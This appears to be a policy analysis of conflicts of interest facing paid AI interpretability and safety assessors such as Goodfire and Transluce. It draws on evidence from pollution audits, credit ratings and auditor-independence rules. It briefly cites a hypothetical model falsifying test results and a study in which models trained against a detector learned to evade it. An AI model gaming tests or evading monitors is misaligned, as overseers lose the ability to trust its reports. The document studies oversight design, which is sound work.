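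Because Goodfire plans to sell to several developers, its staff will hold confidential information about companies that compete with one another. Goodfire's researchers are due to see internal models at OpenAI and, according to ITHome, signals recorded during training. OpenAI can easily keep the weights and activations on its own machines, along with any sparse autoencoder that Goodfire trains on those activations. A stolen autoencoder would reveal something about which concepts the model represents, but would be of little direct use on another company's model.

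The researchers' own knowledge is harder to contain. Suppose a Goodfire researcher spends two months discovering that training on a certain kind of coding task causes OpenAI's model to falsify test results. The researcher then visits a second developer whose model has begun to do the same. The researcher will naturally look at the coding tasks first and may find the cause in a day, so the second developer can benefit without anyone copying a file.

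OpenAI could fairly complain that it had paid for its rival's shortcut, but anyone worried about AI safety would want the rival to have it. Strict secrecy would stop a supplier that works with many developers from spreading knowledge about dangerous faults, which is one of the main benefits of having such a supplier. Contracts often protect a customer's particular data and plans while leaving the supplier's employees free to use their general skill. Protected information and general skill are hard to separate in a young field, where knowing which fault to look for can be most of the skill.

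Goodfire could assign separate teams to competing customers, as law firms and consultancies do. This is difficult for a small company because it has few staff to divide. If Goodfire had twelve people who could work on the largest models and three developers as customers, each developer would get four, and a specialist in one method could help only one developer. Goodfire would also have to decide how much McGrath and the other senior researchers may know about each project, since they would normally want to learn from all of them.

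Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire, competes with OpenAI, Goodfire's newest customer, and runs a large interpretability team that could use Goodfire's discoveries. Mehta counts such in-house teams among the main risks to Goodfire's business and notes Amodei's plan for Anthropic to detect problems in models reliably by 2027. If Goodfire found a better way to monitor a training run at OpenAI, Anthropic's researchers would immediately see its value. Anthropic's small stake doesn't entitle it to hear about the method, but it gives the two companies a reason to stay in touch, and OpenAI has to trust them not to discuss its affairs.

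Goodfire may also compete with its customers. The Series B press release classed it among the "neolabs", companies that pursue new ways of training models, and contrasted these with "scaling labs" such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the same month, Goodfire offered to build custom frontier models for a few partners. A developer willing to show its training methods to a company that only makes diagnostic tools might hesitate if that company also sells models or helps others train them.

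A change of owner would cause problems for all of Goodfire's customers at once. If Goodfire worked for Google in 2027 and OpenAI bought it in 2028, OpenAI would employ people who knew about Google's unreleased models. Google's contract could say that a sale ends the work and that Goodfire must delete Google's data, but the researchers would still remember what they had learned. Developers who read about the talks of summer 2026 now have to consider who might own Goodfire in a few years before they give its staff access.

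Goodfire has published little about how it would handle these conflicts. On 22 May 2026 it announced that it had obtained a SOC 2 Type II certification. For a Type II report, an outside accounting firm tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months, such as whether it promptly closed the accounts of people who had left. A developer should want this before it hands over data. But the examination mainly covers data security, and it wouldn't normally settle whether Menlo's director should leave the room when Goodfire's board discusses OpenAI.

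In its funding announcements, Goodfire doesn't describe any rule on what Anthropic or Menlo may learn about its other customers. The contracts may well contain such rules, since OpenAI knew about Anthropic's investment before it gave Goodfire access. From the conflict disclosures in its protocols, OpenAI should at least learn whether an individual researcher has recently worked with a rival. These disclosures protect OpenAI better than they protect the public, because readers of Goodfire's findings don't see them.

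### Transluce's money

Transluce is a nonprofit with no shareholders, so Anthropic can't own a fraction of it, and its founders and donors wouldn't share $5 billion if OpenAI wanted its tools. OpenAI could still hire its researchers, and some of its income already comes from developers who are customers. When Transluce appealed for $11 million in donations, customers provided about a fifth of its funding. If it raised the full amount and this made up the other four-fifths, customers would pay about $2.75 million a year. Losing a developer that paid half of that would cut Transluce's income by a tenth, which would hurt but probably not close it. For the pilot at OpenAI, Transluce receives computing and workspace instead of a fee.

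Donations can create conflicts similar to Menlo's. A donor who gave Transluce $2 million and owned $200 million of Anthropic shares would lose more than they had given if Transluce published a damaging report on Claude. Even if the donor asked for nothing, staff who knew where the money came from might be more cautious about Anthropic. A single large donor could matter more to Transluce than all its customers combined, so readers would need to know who the largest donors are and what they own.

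Tax filings show only part of this. American charities file a public annual return, Form 990, which lists their directors and the pay of their top staff. It separates donations from income for services, so it can show how far an organisation depends on paying customers. Most charities can keep their donors' names out of the public copy. The return generally leaves donated use of equipment and office space out of revenue, so support of the kind OpenAI is providing might not appear there. As a private company, Goodfire doesn't have to publish even this much.

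Like Goodfire, Transluce works with competing developers and may learn their secrets. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Docent, and Transluce's staff are about to read OpenAI's internal transcripts. Transluce has less to gain than Goodfire from keeping what it learns, but a researcher who has read thousands of transcripts from an unreleased OpenAI model would know things about it that Google DeepMind would like to know.

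If Transluce's report on the pilot also listed every developer that pays it, the amounts, and any free computing it receives, readers could judge its financial ties without waiting for a tax return.

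## How payment and ownership affect outside examiners: evidence from other industries, and safeguards

Nobody seems to have measured whether payment biases interpretability suppliers such as Goodfire and Transluce, which have existed for only about two years. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, there is also little evidence on how well alternatives to payment by the examined company work. The best evidence comes from older industries, in which companies have long paid outsiders to examine them.

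### Factories that chose their own auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's regulator.

This system had strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing the job properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

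*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Each chosen factory had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits called back-checks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

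The researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported only 7% of readings for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, as above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Factories | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
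|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an auditor assigned and paid from the pool | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors.

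The factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than under the old system. Most of this reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The size of the reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

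Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. They expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, one with a reputation for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. The bonuses probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when they began. But every assigned auditor became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

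The experiment is strong evidence that examiners may misreport when the examined company chooses and pays them, even if the rules set penalties for misreporting. The effect is probably a different size in AI. Gujarat's regulator hardly read the audits, whereas journalists and other researchers will read Transluce's report on OpenAI, and Transluce has a reputation to lose. Pollution also has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, while deception by a language model has no comparable limit. An assessor could therefore be lenient without falsifying a number, for instance by choosing an easy test or describing a bad result gently.

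Back-checks could be easier in AI than in Gujarat. The typical back-check took place ten days after the audit, by which time a factory's emissions might have changed. A saved copy of a model doesn't change, so a second team can run the same test on it months later.

### Ratings after bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, then switched too. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched, then rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

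Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. The higher rating cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds with a greater conflict of interest, which were those that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

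A later study, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), accepts that the ratings rose but explains the rise differently. It reports that once agencies charged issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. It also argues that a contract with an issuer should give an agency more private information, so S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned something good about the borrower. Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency can get better at telling safe bonds from risky ones while rating all of them slightly too high.

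*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings lean towards what the paying investor would like to hear. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

The finding about large fees is the most worrying for suppliers. A rating agency has thousands of issuers as customers and would lose little by offending a typical one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each is more like the issuers for which S&P raised its ratings. The finding about private information favours suppliers, since it suggests that an outsider may learn enough through a contract to outweigh some loss of independence. But investors can eventually check ratings against actual defaults, whereas a model's hidden fault may never be discovered, or only after the developer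 has replaced the model.

### What US auditors may not sell to the companies they audit

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to the public companies they audit. The ban covers nine categories, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and legal services. *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, from the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that the ban rests on the principles that an auditor must not manage the client, audit its own work, or advocate for the client.

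An accounting firm that keeps a company's books and also audits them may find its own mistake. If it reports the mistake, it could lose its bookkeeping contract or be sued. The same problem arises if an auditor designs the client's accounting software and the software produces wrong figures. The SEC asks whether a reasonable investor would believe that the auditor could stay impartial in such a position.

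The ban still allows auditors to sell the forbidden services to companies they don't audit. They can also point out weaknesses in a client's systems and recommend improvements, as long as someone else makes them. Tax advice remains legal if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

The rules announced in the SEC's *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2003) require companies to disclose what they pay their auditor for audits, audit-related work, tax services and everything else. They also bar audit partners from earning money for selling other services to the companies they audit. If someone who spent more than ten hours on an audit takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, the audit firm can't audit that client again for at least a year.

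The evidence that non-audit services make audits worse is surprisingly weak. *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared the fees paid from 1995 to 2000 by companies that had to correct ("restate") their published accounts with the fees paid by similar companies that did not. The data came from six of the seven largest audit firms, according to a letter that Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2003) sent to the SEC.

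Kinney and colleagues found no significant link between restatements and fees for information systems or internal audit work, both of which the Act bans. If these services had compromised auditors, companies that bought more of them should have restated their accounts more often. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services had fewer restatements, perhaps because the auditors came to know the company better. Higher fees went with more restatements only for a mixed group of unspecified services.

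There is some evidence that investors worry about these fees. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that when companies first disclosed the fees, those with larger fees than expected tended to do worse on the stock market than their peers. The researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for a riskier audit. This suggests that investors trusted those audits less, which matters because an audit nobody believes is of little use, but it doesn't show that the audits were worse.

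Restatements are also a poor way to detect the harm from self-review, which the ban is meant to prevent. They record only mistakes that somebody found and corrected, and an auditor that overlooks its own mistake may leave no trace. Kinney and colleagues were therefore least likely to see this kind of harm. Their results still count against the idea that selling a company any other service ruins an audit.

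### Four conflicts for suppliers

The pollution and bond studies most directly address the conflict created by depending on one customer. A supplier that gets half of its income from OpenAI has more to lose by offending it than one that gets a twentieth. Assessors who take no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that assessors who need access to future models may feel pressure to avoid findings that could end it. Transluce takes no fees from OpenAI, but losing access to OpenAI's internal transcripts would end its project there.

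The hope of future work or an acquisition can influence a supplier that earns nothing from the developer today. Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to be lenient because factories could hire them again, and assigning auditors at random largely removed that reason. Transluce hopes to do a second assessment at OpenAI, and an outside body could in principle award that work. But nobody can assign acquisitions at random, and OpenAI has already considered buying Goodfire. Goodfire has no equivalent of the ban on paying audit partners for sales, and a researcher there who owns shares would profit from an acquisition offer by the developer whose models they are examining.

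Shareholding could bias a supplier in more than one direction. Because of its ties to Anthropic and Menlo Ventures, Goodfire might be too kind to Anthropic's models or too harsh on OpenAI's. The closest available evidence comes from investor-paid ratings, where those paying for the rating also had a financial interest in the company being rated. None of these studies tests the effect of a small shareholder that takes no part in the work, which is Anthropic's position as far as anyone knows.

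Self-review is the most serious conflict of interest for a firm that both repairs and assesses a model, because it remains even if the staff are honest and nobody pays them. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and Goodfire's probes find 80, which OpenAI repairs. If Goodfire examines the model again with similar probes, it may find none of the remaining 20 and honestly report that the model is clean. An assessor whose methods also catch 80% of faults, but miss different ones, would find about 16 of the 20.

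The accounting evidence gives only weak support for treating self-review this severely, but the technical evidence is stronger. In *HACKTRACE*, a detector used in training stopped working, while one kept out of training still caught nearly all the cheats. An accounting firm that checks its own books may miss its own mistakes, but the books don't change in response to how they are checked, as a model can during training.

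Transluce would have the same conflict if it designed a new deception test for OpenAI and later judged how well OpenAI tests for deception. It could tell OpenAI that its present tests miss a common form of deception without creating a conflict, much as an auditor may recommend better controls. The conflict could also arise at Anthropic, which uses Transluce's tool Docent. If Anthropic relied on Docent to find misbehaviour in its transcripts and hired Transluce to assess that process, Transluce would be assessing its own tool.

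Payment creates much less of a conflict of interest for a firm that only sells tools and makes no public claims about safety. When Rakuten buys a detector for private data from Goodfire, no outsider relies on Goodfire's opinion of Rakuten. Goodfire might exaggerate the detector's accuracy, but Rakuten can test it on its own messages and stop paying if it works badly.

Most of Goodfire's planned work at OpenAI is similar. A probe that helps an engineer find a bad training task is useful even if Goodfire hopes OpenAI will buy the company. The conflict of interest becomes serious if OpenAI or Goodfire offers the work as evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI has already introduced Goodfire as one of four independent assessors, so some readers may take its involvement as a sign that OpenAI's models are safe, although Goodfire has never said so.

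Repair and assessment may also suit different problems. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Apollo Research is sceptical of selling assessments to developers as help with debugging. When a developer already wants to fix a fault, its own engineers are better placed to do so than an outsider. Outsiders are most needed to find the faults that the developer has the least reason to examine, and the developer is unlikely to pay much for that help.

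### Safeguards and what they cost

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has one of the stricter policies on payment. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts API credits from six companies, which it names, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Credits can't pay salaries, so they create less dependence than a fee. Still, if a developer withdrew its credits after a harsh report, AVERI would have to find money to replace them.

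An outside examiner that takes no payment may still tell the public little about a model's safety. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without compensation. The test ran on secure hardware, which hid AVERI's questions from Google and Google's weights from AVERI. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. This was reasonable because the purpose was to try out the method, but the lack of payment didn't give the public any more information about whether the model was safe.

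METR relies on philanthropic funding. Donations protect an evaluator from losing its income when it criticises a developer, but they limit how fast it can grow, as Eric Ho argued before he co-founded Goodfire. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and that only a few hundred people in all were dedicated evaluators of frontier AI safety. Donors, like investors who pay for ratings, can also have preferences about the results, and a donor who fears AI may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one.

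A pool could raise more money. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an industry levy or a regulator-run fund, among other options. A 0.1% levy on revenue would raise $10 million a year from a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, nearly as much as Transluce's fundraising target. If the developers jointly control the pool, they can cut off funding to an assessor they all dislike. If joining is voluntary, the least careful developers can stay out. The paper recommends research on payment models instead of choosing one, and several people who wrote it work for organisations that a levy might fund.

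Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares only about losses it has to cover. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $500 million one.

Brundage has also proposed a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. The Gujarat experiment supports taking the choice away from the company, although it also changed the source of payment. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. If developers can choose any auditor, Illinois will have much the same system that failed in Gujarat.

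Assignment by a third party requires many competent assessors. The researchers in Gujarat had 18 audit firms to assign in the first year and 27 in the second, all doing much the same standard work. Very few organisations can interpret the activations of a frontier model. A random draw might give that job to specialists in biological weapons, and if the draw includes only qualified firms, a developer may be able to guess the result. The assigning body would also have to exclude firms that had repaired the model or that had a rival of the developer as a shareholder, which would leave even fewer.

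A second assessor could repeat a sample of the tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat. This would catch false results and might make the first assessor more careful, but the developer would have to give another group of outsiders access to its systems. Repeating tests also wouldn't find problems that neither assessor thought to test for.

Publication rights let an assessor report a bad result without the developer's approval. OpenAI, for example, has given Transluce editorial control of its report, while keeping the right to request redactions. Developers may, however, show less to assessors who have these rights. One compromise is to let another outsider read the unredacted text. METR has done this with one developer's safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Publication rights also don't help if a supplier withholds a bad result to protect a future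 sale.

Disclosing revenue shares is easy by comparison. A supplier could state that 30% of its revenue came from OpenAI (25 percentage points for tools and 5 for assessments). It could also list its shareholders, any free computing it receives, and any talks about selling the company. Rivals would learn something about its prices, and a buyer might insist on keeping talks secret. Readers would still have to guess how far to discount a report, and disclosure may not reduce the bias itself.

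| Safeguard | Dependence on a customer | Self-review | Shareholding | Future work or acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing developers' cash | Reduces it, but the need for access remains | No effect | No effect | Removes hope of fees |
| Donations or pooled payment | Reduces it, but creates dependence on the donor or pool | No effect | No effect | Reduces hope of fees |
| Assignment by a third party | Reduces it | Helps if the assigner excludes firms that repaired the model | Helps if the assigner checks ownership | Removes the reward for leniency in repeat work, but not hope of a sale |
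| Publication rights | Helps a supplier that is willing to speak | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Disclosure | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it, if talks are included |
| Different firms for repair and assessment | No effect | Removes it | No effect | No effect |

The main objection to strict independence is that it may reduce the assessor's access and skill. The evidence on bonds and tax services gives this some support, since in both cases a closer commercial relationship was associated with better results by at least one measure. The objection is also plausible for interpretability, because a researcher who has spent three months fitting probes to OpenAI's models will know things about them that a newcomer would need weeks to discover. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.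 In a field this small, each period would make some of the best-qualified people unavailable.

The accounting rules suggest a way to keep most of that skill, because they let a firm hold two roles with different clients, though not with the same one. Goodfire could repair OpenAI's models and assess those of a developer it has never worked for, if its owners had no stake in the result. At OpenAI, it could give its probes and notes to a separate assessor, which would start from them and then test the repaired model by other methods. OpenAI would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets and pay for some work twice.
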